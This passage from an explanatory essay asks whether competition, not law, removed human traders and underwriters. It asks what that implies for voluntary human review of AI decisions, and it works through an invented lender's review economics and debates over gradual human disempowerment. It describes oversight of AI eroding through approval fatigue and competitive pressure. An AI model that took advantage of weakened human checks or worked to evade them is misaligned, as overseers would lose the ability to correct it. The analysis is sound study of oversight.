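# How competition, not law, displaced human traders and underwriters, and what that suggests about human review of AI

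## How traders and underwriters decided, and what replaced them

In the early 1980s people made most of the everyday decisions in finance. Dealers on exchange floors set share prices, underwriters read files and granted or refused mortgages, and insurers' staff decided which drivers and householders to cover and at what price. Software now makes most of these decisions in rich countries, and people see mainly the cases it passes to them. The change came at different times in different businesses. The London Stock Exchange closed its floor in 1992, while the Chicago Mercantile Exchange kept most of its trading pits until 2015, according to Hasbrouck's *Securities Trading* (2024). American mortgage lenders largely replaced human assessment of credit risk with the predictions of statistical models in the 1990s (Foote, Loewenstein and Willen, *Technological Innovation in Mortgage Underwriting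 and the Growth in Credit*).

No law ordered firms to replace human traders and underwriters. Some people infer from this that a firm that pays staff to check an AI system's decisions will lose to one that does not. Others answer that rules played a larger part than this account suggests, that human judgment survived where it was profitable, or that finance is a special case. Did competition, rather than law, remove human judgment from trading, lending and insurance? If so, how strongly does that support the prediction that human review of AI decisions will disappear wherever firms are free to drop it?

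### One order, on the floor and in the book

A share has two prices at any moment. The bid is the highest price anyone is publicly offering to pay, and the ask is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell. The gap between them is the spread. If the bid is $100 and the ask is $101, someone who buys a share and immediately sells it loses a dollar. A market maker is a trader who continuously offers to buy and to sell, and collects that dollar when a buyer and a seller arrive at the same time.

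A market maker always risks trading with someone who knows more. Suppose a trader knows that a company is about to announce news that will make its shares worth $106, and buys them from the market maker at $101. The market maker has lost $5 a share and needs five ordinary round trips of the same size to earn it back. Economists call this kind of loss adverse selection. It happens when people who know more than a firm accept its offers mainly when those offers are mistaken in their favor. Lenders and insurers run the same risk, since a borrower who privately expects trouble has the most reason to take a loan at too low a rate.

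Until 2008, the New York Stock Exchange assigned each stock to a specialist, a floor dealer who ran the auction in that stock and also traded it for their own or their firm's account. All floor trading in a stock took place at one trading post, where brokers for buyers and sellers gathered around the specialist in what CNN Money's *The role of specialists at the NYSE* (2001) calls the trading crowd.

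Suppose an investor wanted to sell 1,200 shares for at least $50.04 each, and two customers' bids were waiting, one for 1,000 shares at $50.05 and one for 500 at $50.04. (These prices are in cents, but they would have been in fractions of a dollar before US markets finished switching to decimals in 2001.) *New York Stock Exchange Systems and Trading Procedures* (Hasbrouck, Sofianos and Sosebee, 1993) describes the path such an order took. The investor's brokerage firm sent it electronically to SuperDot, the exchange's routing system, which forwarded it to the post where the stock traded. It then appeared on the specialist's screen, the Display Book, which ranked customers' orders by price and then by time of arrival. If an order was large or awkward, the firm instead telephoned its booth at the edge of the floor, where a clerk paged a floor broker. The broker walked the order to the post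 and might sell it bit by bit to hide its full size from the crowd.

At the post, the specialist decided whether to match the order with waiting bids, look for a better price in the crowd, or buy some of the shares. Rules limited this choice. A customer's bid came before the specialist's own at the same price, and the specialist had a duty to buy when buyers ran short. With an order to sell 1,200 shares, a specialist who thought the price would hold might give the first 1,000 to a customer bidding $50.05 and buy the other 200 at the same price. A specialist less sure of the price might let those 200 go to the next customer at $50.04. In 1993, software almost never completed a trade without the specialist. In April 2005, Mondo Visione, a publisher that covers exchanges, still described execution in New York as mostly manual and the screens around the posts as a facade over an old system.

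An electronic order book handles the same sale without anyone looking at it. In Hasbrouck's worked example, the computer compares the incoming order with the bids it holds, sells 1,000 shares at $50.05 and 200 at $50.04, leaves the second bidder waiting for another 300, and shows $50.04 as the new best bid. Most such markets rank orders by price, then put displayed orders ahead of hidden ones, then go by time of arrival. The same book and the same order always produce the same result. The seller gets two dollars less than from the well-disposed specialist, but no seller could have counted on the specialist being well disposed.

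The order book took over only part of the specialist's work. It matches orders, but a person at a keyboard or another program still has to supply the bids and offers. High-frequency trading, which is computer trading that depends on reacting within milliseconds or less, belongs to this second part. People who say that computers replaced floor traders often treat matching orders and supplying them as the same job.

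Hasbrouck notes that the successful electronic trading systems grew out of the limit order book, the list of waiting orders that brokers had once kept on paper. They did not imitate the traders they displaced. In the late 1980s the Chicago Board of Trade developed, but never used, a system called Aurora that did imitate them. It drew the trading pit on a screen and showed traders as small circles and squares, so that a buyer could pick out a particular seller with a mouse.

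### One loan application, on paper and on a screen

Underwriting means deciding whether to lend to or insure someone, and on what terms. Suppose a couple asks to borrow $180,000 toward a house worth $200,000. The loan is 90% of the house's value. For much of the twentieth century, most American lenders wanted that figure to be less than 80% unless the borrower had mortgage insurance, which pays the lender if the borrower defaults. A typical underwriting decision would be to approve the loan on condition that the couple buys this insurance.

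In the paper era, staff typed and compiled each mortgage application by hand, and an underwriter went through the file and denied it, approved it, or approved it with stipulations. National Mortgage Professional's *Jump on the bandwagon* describes a process that took 45 to 60 days. Underwriters judged what the trade called the three Cs: credit (whether the applicant had repaid past debts), capacity (whether the income was enough), and collateral (what the house was worth). According to Zhao in *Underwriting*, a history of the practice, they followed no fixed sequence and weighed a file's strong points against its weak ones. If a couple had steady jobs, savings worth three months of payments, and a bankruptcy four years earlier, one underwriter might think the jobs and savings made up for the bankruptcy, and a colleague might not.

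The insurance half of the couple's request shows how early software handled such a file. *GENIUS Automated Underwriting System* (Golibersuch, Towne and Wiebe, 1995) describes the program that a General Electric subsidiary, one of the larger US mortgage insurers, ran nationwide from June 1993. An application had about a hundred attributes, which allowed something like 10<sup>24</sup> combinations, too many to list with an answer for each, so the designers split the judgment into a tree of smaller ones. For "assets", the program looked at the couple's down payment, the source of their money and their savings, which it placed in the band of two to four months. Each band carried a number. The program combined the numbers, looked up the result in a table, and rated the assets excellent, good, fair or poor. That rating was then one input to a broader judgment of the applicants, and so on up to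 a recommendation for the whole file.

For each branch of the tree, an expert underwriter gave opinions on 5 to 10% of the possible combinations, and an algorithm worked out the numbers that would reproduce those opinions. The designers also wrote in some exceptions, so the couple's old bankruptcy would go to a human underwriter however good the rest of their credit looked. The system assessed an application in a few seconds, while an underwriter working in the traditional way needed 15 to 45 minutes.

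GENIUS was thus largely a copy of expert opinion. The builders of the models that came to dominate mortgage lending instead used records of past borrowers to measure which facts were associated with default. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-chartered companies that buy mortgages from American lenders, tested such models in the 1990s and found that they predicted default better than human underwriters did. Zhao adds that this held only if the information entered was accurate. Both companies built automated underwriting systems and distributed them to lenders. According to Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, around two thirds of US mortgages went through one of the two systems in 2023.

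### Three things that "automation" can mean

In some cases software only carries out a decision that a person has made. The New York exchange already moved three quarters of its orders electronically in 1992, but specialists still made the decisions. The SuperDot and Display Book systems only carried, sorted and reported orders.

In other cases, the software makes a recommendation. GENIUS gave one of four (approve, minor review, in-depth review or decline), and the underwriter then made the final decision.

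Sometimes the software decides. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, began using a system called CLUES in February 1993. *Countrywide Loan-Underwriting Expert System* (Talebzadeh, Mandutianu and Winner, 1995) reports that the company funded any loan CLUES approved without further review, and that by 1995 the system was processing more than 8,500 loans a month. CLUES could not refuse a loan, and any it did not approve went to a human underwriter. Electronic order books also make decisions, but only about which orders trade with each other.

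In practice, it is hard to keep a system that recommends from becoming one that decides. Many underwriters distrusted GENIUS at first, but within two years, its builders write, they relied on it heavily. Underwriters approved 98% of the loans it recommended for approval, but agreement rates don't show how much independent judgment was left. Overall agreement was 90% in the first month, when the doubters were presumably still checking, and it stayed there for two years, so underwriters could have agreed that often whether or not they studied each file. They also accepted a number of loans that GENIUS recommended declining, and borrowers on those loans fell behind at nearly four times the rate of borrowers on loans it had recommended for approval. This supports the software's recommendations, though an insurer may sometimes take on a riskier loan knowingly.

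### What the law can do

In this report, competition rather than mandate displaced people if the law left firms free to keep them involved in decisions, but firms replaced them because rivals using software were winning customers or earning more, or were expected to. We can test whether this is true of a given case by asking what would have happened to a firm that kept using people. The cause was competition if the firm would have lost customers to cheaper or faster rivals, and a mandate if a regulator would have stopped it.

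The law can take four positions on replacing people with programs. It can be neutral, as it roughly was toward GENIUS and CLUES. Fair-lending rules applied to both human underwriters and programs, and the insurer behind GENIUS got a legal opinion to make sure its system complied. The insurer's motives were commercial. The system's builders describe an industry in which prompt service mattered most and price put constant pressure on costs. Countrywide was growing fast and expected a 60% gain in productivity, according to American Banker's *IBM, Countrywide to Offer Expert System for Mortgages*. Neutral law gives the clearest evidence, because competition is then the likely cause if people are replaced, and something about their work must have been worth paying for if they stay.

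The law can also require machines, for instance by ordering every exchange to match orders by computer. The American cases above involved no such order. Congress came closest in 1975, when it gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, power to oversee and facilitate the move to electronic trading. This encouraged the move, so "neutral" is a slightly generous description of the law on stock markets even before the later rules.

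The government can also require people to make the decision. In 2013 the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a government agency that insures mortgages, began requiring manual underwriting for applicants with a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income, according to Mortgage News Daily's *FHA Reinstates Manual Underwriting for Some Riskier Loans*. The agency dropped the requirement in August 2016, and Gao, Yi and Zhang (2024) have studied the effects. It brought the rule back on March 18, 2019, because risky loans were piling up in its portfolio, ABA Banking Journal (2019) reported. A requirement can also cover only part of a decision. Under FHA guidance, a human underwriter judges the appraisal of the house whatever score the software gives the borrower.

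This is the difference between mandated human review, where a law or regulator requires a person to check or make a decision, and voluntary human review, where the firm chooses to have a person do so. A lender who had an underwriter read one of those low-score files in 2017 was reviewing voluntarily. Two years later, the FHA required the same review for the same sort of file. One can therefore learn little about competition from the number of human reviewers without knowing which of them the firm could have let go.

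Finally, the law can favor one side while requiring neither, and most of the argument over the stock market is about this case. The SEC's Order Protection Rule (Rule 611 of Regulation NMS, adopted in 2005) stops trades at prices worse than a quotation displayed elsewhere, but only if a computer can accept that quotation automatically. Suppose one exchange shows a bid of $50.05 that a person must answer, and another shows an automatic bid of $50.04. A broker may sell at $50.04, which the rule would prevent if the $50.05 bid were also automatic. Exchanges could keep their human dealers under this rule, but the dealers' prices lost a protection that the machines' prices had. If such an exchange then lost business, its rivals and the rule both contributed. On June 11, 2026, the SEC proposed to rescind the rule (Newsfile, *SEC Proposes Rescission of Regulation NMS Rules 611 and 610(e)*, 2026),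 and Lyudvig (2026), in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms*, expected changes early in 2027 at the soonest.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac don't fit neatly into any of the four positions. They buy only loans that meet their standards, so lenders who want to sell to them have to underwrite to those standards. No law requires lenders to sell to them. But Congress chartered both companies, and they are such large buyers that they can push the whole industry toward their software in a way an ordinary rival cannot.

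## The view that competition removes human review no law protects

Several writers on AI expect that where the law doesn't require human reviewers, firms will have to drop them to stay in business. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover by machines, because machines will become the more competitive choice for one job after another. They expect AI systems to make better and faster decisions than people about investments, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that kept strict human oversight would then probably be at a significant disadvantage to one that gave it up, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive".

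They argue that software has advantages besides speed and quality. A firm can copy it cheaply, while a human expert takes years to train. A firm that employs people must pay taxes on wages and meet minimum-wage and safety rules, and few such costs apply to AI. A firm that expects software to take over a task also has less reason to train people to do it, which presumably leaves fewer people able to check the software later.

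David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, said in an August 2025 interview with the careers organization 80,000 Hours that involving people in important decisions will look irresponsible once machines are better at making them. For example, he said, a hospital that put a human surgeon in charge would seem to be gambling with the patient's life. He thinks competitive pressure would produce this result even if everyone preferred to keep people in charge. If he is right, firms can't count on customers to pay extra for a human reviewer.

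### Earlier versions

The idea predates today's AI systems. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) described a scenario in which companies that run without people have replaced all human institutions. Idealists might found the first of these companies to make an industry such as finance or manufacturing more open or efficient. No person or organization would be responsible for the resulting economy, so there might be nobody to coordinate safety measures. They presented this as a danger to avoid, not a forecast, and it concerns whole firms more than human review of decisions.

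In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) told what he called a speculative story about how a firm could stop checking its AI's work. At first, people examine the output carefully. After months or years with nothing to correct, the firm removes the checks to save effort. In his example, an AI has produced successful advertisements for a year from detailed human descriptions, and the company starts simply telling it to come up with the next campaign. In the story, firms that resist this change lose to competitors that adopt it.

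Later that year, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) compared a company that refuses to adopt AI to a clothing maker that still uses manual looms. The comparison is about production, though, and a company can buy the new loom and still inspect the cloth. Their more relevant point is that people may gradually stop making decisions without choosing to. As firms hand more work to AI, business moves faster and becomes harder for people to follow, and handing over a little more seems sensible each time.

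### Finance as the precedent

Danielsson and Uthemann, two economists who study financial crises, make the argument about finance itself. In *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges arising from artificial intelligence* (2025), they consider the proposal that people should approve or supervise whatever AI does in financial firms. They reply that human experts cannot effectively oversee systems that work at machine speed, and that in highly competitive markets the firms that remove people from the process gain an advantage. Firms usually promise to keep people involved in all but the most innocuous tasks, a promise the two economists call "not credible". In a later note for the Systemic Risk Centre at the London School of Economics (2025), they write that banks using AI gain immediate advantages in trading, customer service and risk management, and that competitors must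 follow or risk losing market share and even failing. In both pieces they assert these advantages without measuring them.

Danielsson and Uthemann also suggest that central banks consider emergency lending that starts automatically, since a crisis among AI-run banks could unfold in minutes. Central banks don't compete for customers, so speed is the only reason here for leaving people out of the decision.

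Trading is also a precedent for markets outside finance. In the Google DeepMind paper *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine AI assistants that bargain for their users, for example over a hotel room that two travelers want for the same night. They think users may come to prefer faster and faster bargaining, which they call high-frequency negotiation after high-frequency trading, and that people will often be unable to oversee such systems in real time. A traveler who insisted on approving every counteroffer would presumably lose the room to one who let the assistant bargain alone.

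*The HFT Economy*, an unsigned essay, uses the example of the New York specialists most explicitly. It presents their replacement as the template for every market that depends on cognitive work, and compares any profit margin that rests on the cost of human thinking to a spread that cheaper software will narrow. But the specialists made decisions themselves rather than checking a machine's, so the analogy extends to reviewers only if they are as dispensable as the people who once did the work.

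Others use finance mainly as a warning. In the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within an hour, and automated trading contributed to the fall. Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, points out that nobody on Wall Street wanted the crash and that the algorithms moved too fast for people to oversee. The crash is evidence of what can happen when people no longer check each trade, but it does little to explain why they stopped.

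Underwriting comes up much less often in these arguments, but it may be the better comparison. People have minutes or hours to read a loan file, just as they do for much of the office work that firms now give to AI.

### The argument in steps

Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Having people check a machine's decisions costs money and takes time.
2. Customers and trading partners choose on price, speed or accuracy, and few will pay extra for human review as such.
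3. Rivals may drop review, and some of them will.
4. A firm that keeps review therefore loses business to those rivals.
5. Review therefore ends across the market, without anyone deciding that it should.

Competition can remove human review in several ways. Managers may copy a rival that has dropped it, or a firm with reviewers may shrink as its customers leave. Investors may prefer firms that can grow without hiring, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, and new firms may never hire reviewers. None of this requires anyone to think review is worthless. A manager may believe that every firm in the industry should keep its reviewers and still dismiss their own, because one firm could not save the practice by itself.

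The argument applies to voluntary human review, but some people who make it also doubt that laws requiring review would protect it for long. Kulveit and colleagues, for example, expect companies that profit from replacing people to use their growing wealth to influence policy.

The weak point is between the third step and the fourth. Review catches mistakes, and mistakes cost money, so a firm that drops its reviewers could lose more than it saves. Whether it does depends on four quantities. For each decision, review adds to a firm's profit only if

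*pL* > *c* + *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong decision minus the chance that the reviewer spoils a right one. *L* is the loss the firm itself bears from an error, *c* is the cost of the review, and *d* is the profit on business lost to delay.

### An invented lender

Suppose a lender uses software to decide on applications for $10,000 loans, and an underwriter then reads each file and can overrule the software. (All the figures are invented.) In every 1,000 applications, the software makes 30 mistakes that would cost the lender $4,000 each. The underwriter corrects 12 of them but adds 2 equally costly mistakes, so the review prevents a net 10 mistakes. That makes *p* 1% and *pL* $40 an application.

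The underwriter's time costs $25 a file. Review also delays the answer by a day, and 1% of applicants give up during the wait. Each would have brought in $500 toward the lender's overheads and profit, so *d* is $5. Review saves $40 and costs $30, so the lender keeps the review even though no law requires it.

Now a rival of the same size, with the same software and figures, stops reviewing and answers at once. The first lender loses 4% of its applicants during the wait instead of 1%, and *d* rises to $20. Review now costs $45 and still saves $40. The software and the underwriter are as good as before, but the lender would earn $5 more per application without the underwriter.

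The rival gives up human review that was earning it $10 an application, but it still makes more money because the extra applicants it attracts are worth up to $15 for each application it already had. Once the first lender drops review too, those applicants go back. Both lenders are then $10 an application worse off than when both reviewed, and neither can gain by being the only one to bring its underwriters back. In this example, competition removes a check that was profitable for both lenders as long as neither dropped it.

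### What happens when the software improves

Now suppose the software improves, but the underwriter still catches 40% of its mistakes and adds 2 new ones per 1,000 files. The last two columns show how much the lender gains or loses per application by keeping review.

| Software's mistakes per 1,000 | Net mistakes removed by review | Saving (*pL*) | If rivals also take a day | If a rival answers at once |
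|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | $40 | +$10 | −$5 |
| 15 | 4 | $16 | −$14 | −$29 |
| 5 | 0 | $0 | −$30 | −$45 |

Halving the software's mistakes cuts the value of review by 60%, because the underwriter has fewer mistakes to catch but makes just as many new ones. At 5 software mistakes per 1,000, the mistakes caught and the mistakes added cancel out. If the software makes fewer than that, *p* is negative, and even free and instant review would lose the lender money. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Duvenaud for 80,000 Hours, said that at this stage involving people would slow the work down and introduce errors that then need correcting, and Duvenaud agreed.

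*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) applies the same reasoning to company boards. It argues that human oversight remains essential there only as long as people are at least competitive with machines, including at monitoring.

The value of *p* can also fall when the software hasn't improved. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review research on people who supervise automated systems. People who must approve one request after another stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. They also lose skills they no longer practice, and AI agents produce material faster than anyone can properly read it. If the invented underwriter grew tired and caught only 6 of the original 30 mistakes, *p* would fall from 1% to 0.4%, just as if the software had halved its errors.

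A manager may not be able to tell these two situations apart, because in both the reviewer costs $25 a file and changes almost nothing. Similarly, the high agreement rates with GENIUS didn't show how closely underwriters read the files, and the long period without corrections in Hendrycks's story could have either cause. Mitchell and colleagues want companies to respond by supporting reviewers better, for example with rotation, training and practice at the underlying work. That could raise *p*, but it would also raise *c*.

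### Harm that the firm doesn't pay for

The firm counts only its own losses in *L*. Suppose each mistake by the lender whose software makes 15 per 1,000 also costs the borrower $6,000 in fees and lost property. The full harm from a mistake is then $10,000, so preventing mistakes in 0.4% of applications saves the lender and its borrowers together $40 an application. Even if rivals also take a day, so that review costs $30, the lender drops it, because it would pay the whole cost and save only $16.

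Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a similar trade-off into a formal model. Their firm chooses a budget *B* for checking its AI agents so as to minimize

*C*(*B*) + *ℓ*(1 − *τ*)(1 − *s*(*B*))*N*

where *C*(*B*) is what the checking costs and *N* is the amount of work the agents do (the letter *N* replaces the paper's own symbol). The share of that work which people can reliably check is *s*, and it grows with the budget. The agents' alignment, *τ*, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely they follow human intentions. Finally, *ℓ* is the price the firm pays for unchecked failures, through lawsuits, insurance premiums or damage to its reputation.

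The firm keeps adding to the budget until another dollar of checking saves only a dollar of expected liability. The best budget therefore rises with *ℓ* and falls as *τ* improves, which matches the roles of *L* and *p* in the lender's case. When *ℓ* is close to zero, the firm spends as little on checking as it can. Catalini and colleagues conclude that it is then rational for firms to deploy AI that nobody has verified, while other people bear the risk.

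In their model, checking falls less sharply than in the lender's all-or-nothing choice, for two reasons. The firm chooses how much to check, so better software leads it to check less but not necessarily to stop. The best budget for checking also rises with *N*, because a firm that uses more agents has more to lose from their failures. But they expect checking to become more expensive, because people learn to judge difficult cases by first handling routine ones, and a firm that automates its junior jobs stops training its future reviewers.

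### From disadvantage to failure

A firm can survive a disadvantage if it earns enough. Suppose the lender's software makes 15 mistakes per 1,000 applications and a rival answers applicants at once, so that keeping the underwriters costs a net $29 an application. A lender that would otherwise earn $200 an application after overheads still earns $171, and can keep the underwriters for as long as its owners accept the expense. One that would otherwise earn $20 loses $9 on every application and eventually runs out of money.

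Competition can also push a firm from the first position toward the second. Rivals that have dropped review can use part of what they save to offer lower interest rates. A lender that keeps review then has to match those rates out of a smaller margin, or lose more applicants and have fewer loans to cover its overheads. On this reasoning, voluntary review should disappear soonest where margins are thin and customers compare offers closely. It could last much longer in a business with loyal customers or few rivals, even if it never pays for itself.

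## The views that rules, or the limits of machines, decide who stays

The invented lender whose software makes 15 mistakes per 1,000 applications had little reason to keep its underwriters, partly because borrowers bore $6,000 of the harm from each mistake. If a court made lenders pay that $6,000, review would save the lender $40 an application instead of $16. Review would cost $30 an application if rivals also took a day, so the lender would hire its underwriters back. Someone who looked only for laws that require reviewers would think the law had played no part, because the ruling doesn't mention human review.

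### Markets run on rules

Some scholars therefore reject the question of whether competition or law displaced people. The political scientist Steven Vogel argues in *Marketcraft* (2018) that governments make markets work through rules, such as those on property, contracts and disclosure. On this view, firms always compete under some rules, and different rules can produce different winners.

According to this argument, human dealers in the stock market lost their business only after regulators changed which prices the law protected. The main example is the Order Protection Rule, which protects only prices that a computer can accept automatically.

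The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who has studied automated trading in most detail, describes the development of automated markets as path-dependent, meaning that early choices and accidents limit what can happen later (MacKenzie 2014). In his account, high-frequency trading firms depend on what happens among exchanges and among regulators, and both groups have their own conflicts. *A Material Sociology of High-Frequency Trading*, a project at his university, Edinburgh, examined very large differences in how much of this trading markets have. If technology and competition alone decided the outcome, markets that could buy the same computers should have ended up more alike. But the differences don't by themselves show that rules were responsible, because markets also differ in what people trade and who trades it.

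MacKenzie's work also gives competition a role. PERC's *Trading at the Speed of Light*, a review of his book of the same name, describes high-frequency trading as a contingent result of the ordinary market pressures of competition and speed. It also mentions powerful groups that resisted algorithms. On this reading, competition pushes markets toward machines, while rules and the people already in charge affect where and when markets adopt them.

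London's exchange closed its floor 13 years before the SEC adopted the Order Protection Rule, which is evidence against crediting the American rules alone. But London had changed its own rules in 1986, when the exchange ended fixed commissions under a settlement with the government and let the same firm act as both broker and dealer. Separating the effect of rules from that of competition would require a market where people lost ground while the rules stayed the same.

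Taxes can also favor machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the United States taxed labor at 25.5 to 33.5%, but software and equipment at about 5% after the tax cuts of 2017. The law therefore favored a program over an underwriter, even if no regulator cared which one a lender used. But this bias affects every industry at once, so it can't explain why some markets automated decades before others.

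### Judgment moves to harder cases and to the models

Many labor economists would dispute that software replaces an underwriter at all. Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, treated a job as a set of tasks. Computers took over the tasks that a programmer could write out as rules, such as sorting records, and made people more productive at the rest, such as solving unfamiliar problems or persuading a client.

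In *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), Autor noted that the number of US bank tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, even though banks had about 400,000 cash machines by then. Each branch needed fewer tellers, which made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, as deregulation also allowed. Tellers spent less time handling cash and more time selling services such as loans and credit cards. This new work didn't protect their jobs permanently, and the number of tellers has since fallen well below the 1980 level.

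A simple condition shows which tasks people keep. Suppose a person costs *w* an hour and completes *h* tasks of acceptable quality in that time, while a machine costs *r* an hour and completes *m*. The firm gives the task to the machine if

*r*/*m* < *w*/*h*

An underwriter who costs $60 an hour and finishes two files in that time costs $30 a file. If a program does an ordinary file for $1, the firm will use it for the ordinary files, even if the underwriter would do them slightly better than the firm requires. On unusual files, the program may make so many errors that an acceptable decision costs $100, so the underwriter keeps those.

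Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications a week and its underwriters spend half an hour on each, for a total of 500 hours. Software then takes over the 800 ordinary files, and the underwriters spend an hour on each of the 200 difficult ones because they now have time to look into them properly. The lender now needs only 200 hours of underwriting, so it would have to attract two and a half times as many applications to keep all its underwriters busy. Cheaper and faster loans may bring in some of that business, but not necessarily enough.

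Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, describe the same balance for the whole economy. Automation displaces people from existing tasks, while new tasks, such as building and maintaining the software, create demand for them elsewhere. In the United States the two effects roughly offset each other in the four decades after 1947, but in the three decades after 1987 displacement sped up and the creation of new tasks slowed. Acemoglu and Restrepo also warn of "so-so" technologies, which add little to productivity but can still replace people, even when they do the task hardly any better.

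The early mortgage systems fit this picture fairly well. People moved from judging individual files to designing systems such as GENIUS and reviewing the loans that CLUES didn't approve. But when CLUES approved an ordinary loan, nobody checked the decision. Economists can be right that human judgment remained valuable, even if most voluntary review of individual decisions disappeared.

Radiology is a popular example of people keeping their jobs alongside good software. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Prospect magazine reported that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, has since increased its number of radiologists by 55%, while using more than 250 AI models. So better prediction doesn't always reduce the number of people doing a job. The example is weaker evidence about voluntary human review, because the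 law restricts who may practice medicine.

Some writers in this tradition want firms to aim for such an outcome. In *How AI Fails Us* (2021), Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues criticize the pursuit of autonomous systems that outperform people and prefer AI that adds to human creativity and cooperation. Their argument is about what to build, and a firm that saves money by replacing people may not follow it.

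The line between ordinary and difficult cases also moves. Programmers once had to write out rules for a task, but current AI systems learn from examples how to do many tasks that nobody could reduce to rules. If software learns to handle the unusual files too, underwriters will need new kinds of difficult work to appear at least as quickly as software takes over the old ones.

### Organizations, liability and trust set the pace

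In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's large economic effects to take decades, even if the software improves quickly. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and they distinguish inventing AI methods from developing products and from adopting those products. They use factories as their model for the delay. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cites electrification as a technology that required changes to organizations and business models. Owners who simply swapped a steam engine for an electric motor gained little until they redesigned their factories.

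Adoption should be slowest where mistakes do serious harm. One example is a tool that Epic, a maker of hospital software, sold for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found. A hospital that relied on those tests would have badly underestimated the value of its doctors' judgment. In the terms used for the invented lender, a firm often doesn't know *p*, the net chance that a reviewer prevents a mistake, until it has used the software in its own business for some time.

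Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to spend a growing share of their working time controlling AI. This nearly contradicts the prediction that human review will disappear, but people can control AI without checking each decision. For example, a person who sets limits for a trading program and watches for unusual losses controls it without approving any trades.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) distinguishes between making a product available and getting people to rely on it. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors used AI, but much of this use was for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is that malpractice liability, professional codes and medical device regulation all discourage doctors from handing over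 decisions. This explanation should stay relevant for longer than the survey figures, which are old for such a fast-moving technology.

The most recent statement of the position comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organizations change. For example, AI may find drugs faster, while clinical trials still take years. They also ask how drug testing could be made quicker, and they criticize resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. So their argument gives no reason to keep a reviewer who makes decisions worse.

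Many of the obstacles cited are legal. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) lists restrictions on who may practice law first among three bottlenecks. Laws like these can explain why mandated review lasts, but they explain little about what firms do when they are free to choose.

Trust is a better reason to expect voluntary review to last. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026), which models when organizations replace people with AI, reports that AI failures in visible roles provoke a stronger backlash, even when they are rare. A reviewer may therefore be worth paying for even when they miss the mistake.

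Public distrust of machines can keep reviewers employed, but a fast rival can still drive them out. The invented lender's software makes 15 mistakes per 1,000 files, each costing $4,000, and an underwriter reduces them to 11. Suppose that a mistake costs the lender another $1,000 in lost reputation if no person looked at the file. Mistakes then cost $75 an application without review (15 × $5,000 ÷ 1,000) and $44 with it, so review saves $31 instead of $16. That barely covers the $30 that review costs if rivals also take a day, and falls well short of the $45 it costs if a rival answers at once. The extra $1,000 would shrink if customers got used to decisions by software.

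The chief objection to the slow-adoption argument is that advanced AI may remove the obstacles itself. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the view that future systems will adapt to each organization, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay their own use. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits lie outside the software, so a better design can't overcome them. They concede in the guide that they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. Even if they are right that adoption will be slow, it can still end with no human reviewers.

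### A critique of gradual disempowerment

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička criticizes forecasts of a gradual decline in human influence, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička argues that these forecasts assume AI will spread smoothly and meet little opposition. Jedlička thinks they include only feedback loops that speed the process up and leave out those that would slow it down, as when people who lose their jobs organize and win new rules.

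He names several mechanisms that could do this. People act on their beliefs about AI, accurate or not, and shared beliefs can turn into movements. Early decisions can commit an industry to one path. Countries with different institutions may adopt AI at different speeds. People may also resist when they feel a machine is taking away their freedom to choose. If the mere expectation of very advanced AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, he calls that a "social singularity."

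Jedlička disputes the premise that the rest of society will stay passive while firms automate. His argument concerns whether rivals will remain free to drop human review. He doesn't test whether a firm that keeps human oversight loses business to one that drops it, and this could be true in every market he discusses. In one of his examples, the Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 and demanded rules on AI were trying to change the terms on which all studios competed.

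His historical cases give mixed support. English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, but Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effects of these attacks were often short-lived. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual forecasts for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His paper is a reason to be less confident in a smooth decline, but he doesn't specify when resistance would succeed, so it can't be used to forecast what would happen instead.

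In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) likewise expect messy and varied results. They compare large AI models to markets and bureaucracies, which also reorganize how people deal with one another, and think AI's effects will depend on how it collides with existing institutions.

### Where the views disagree

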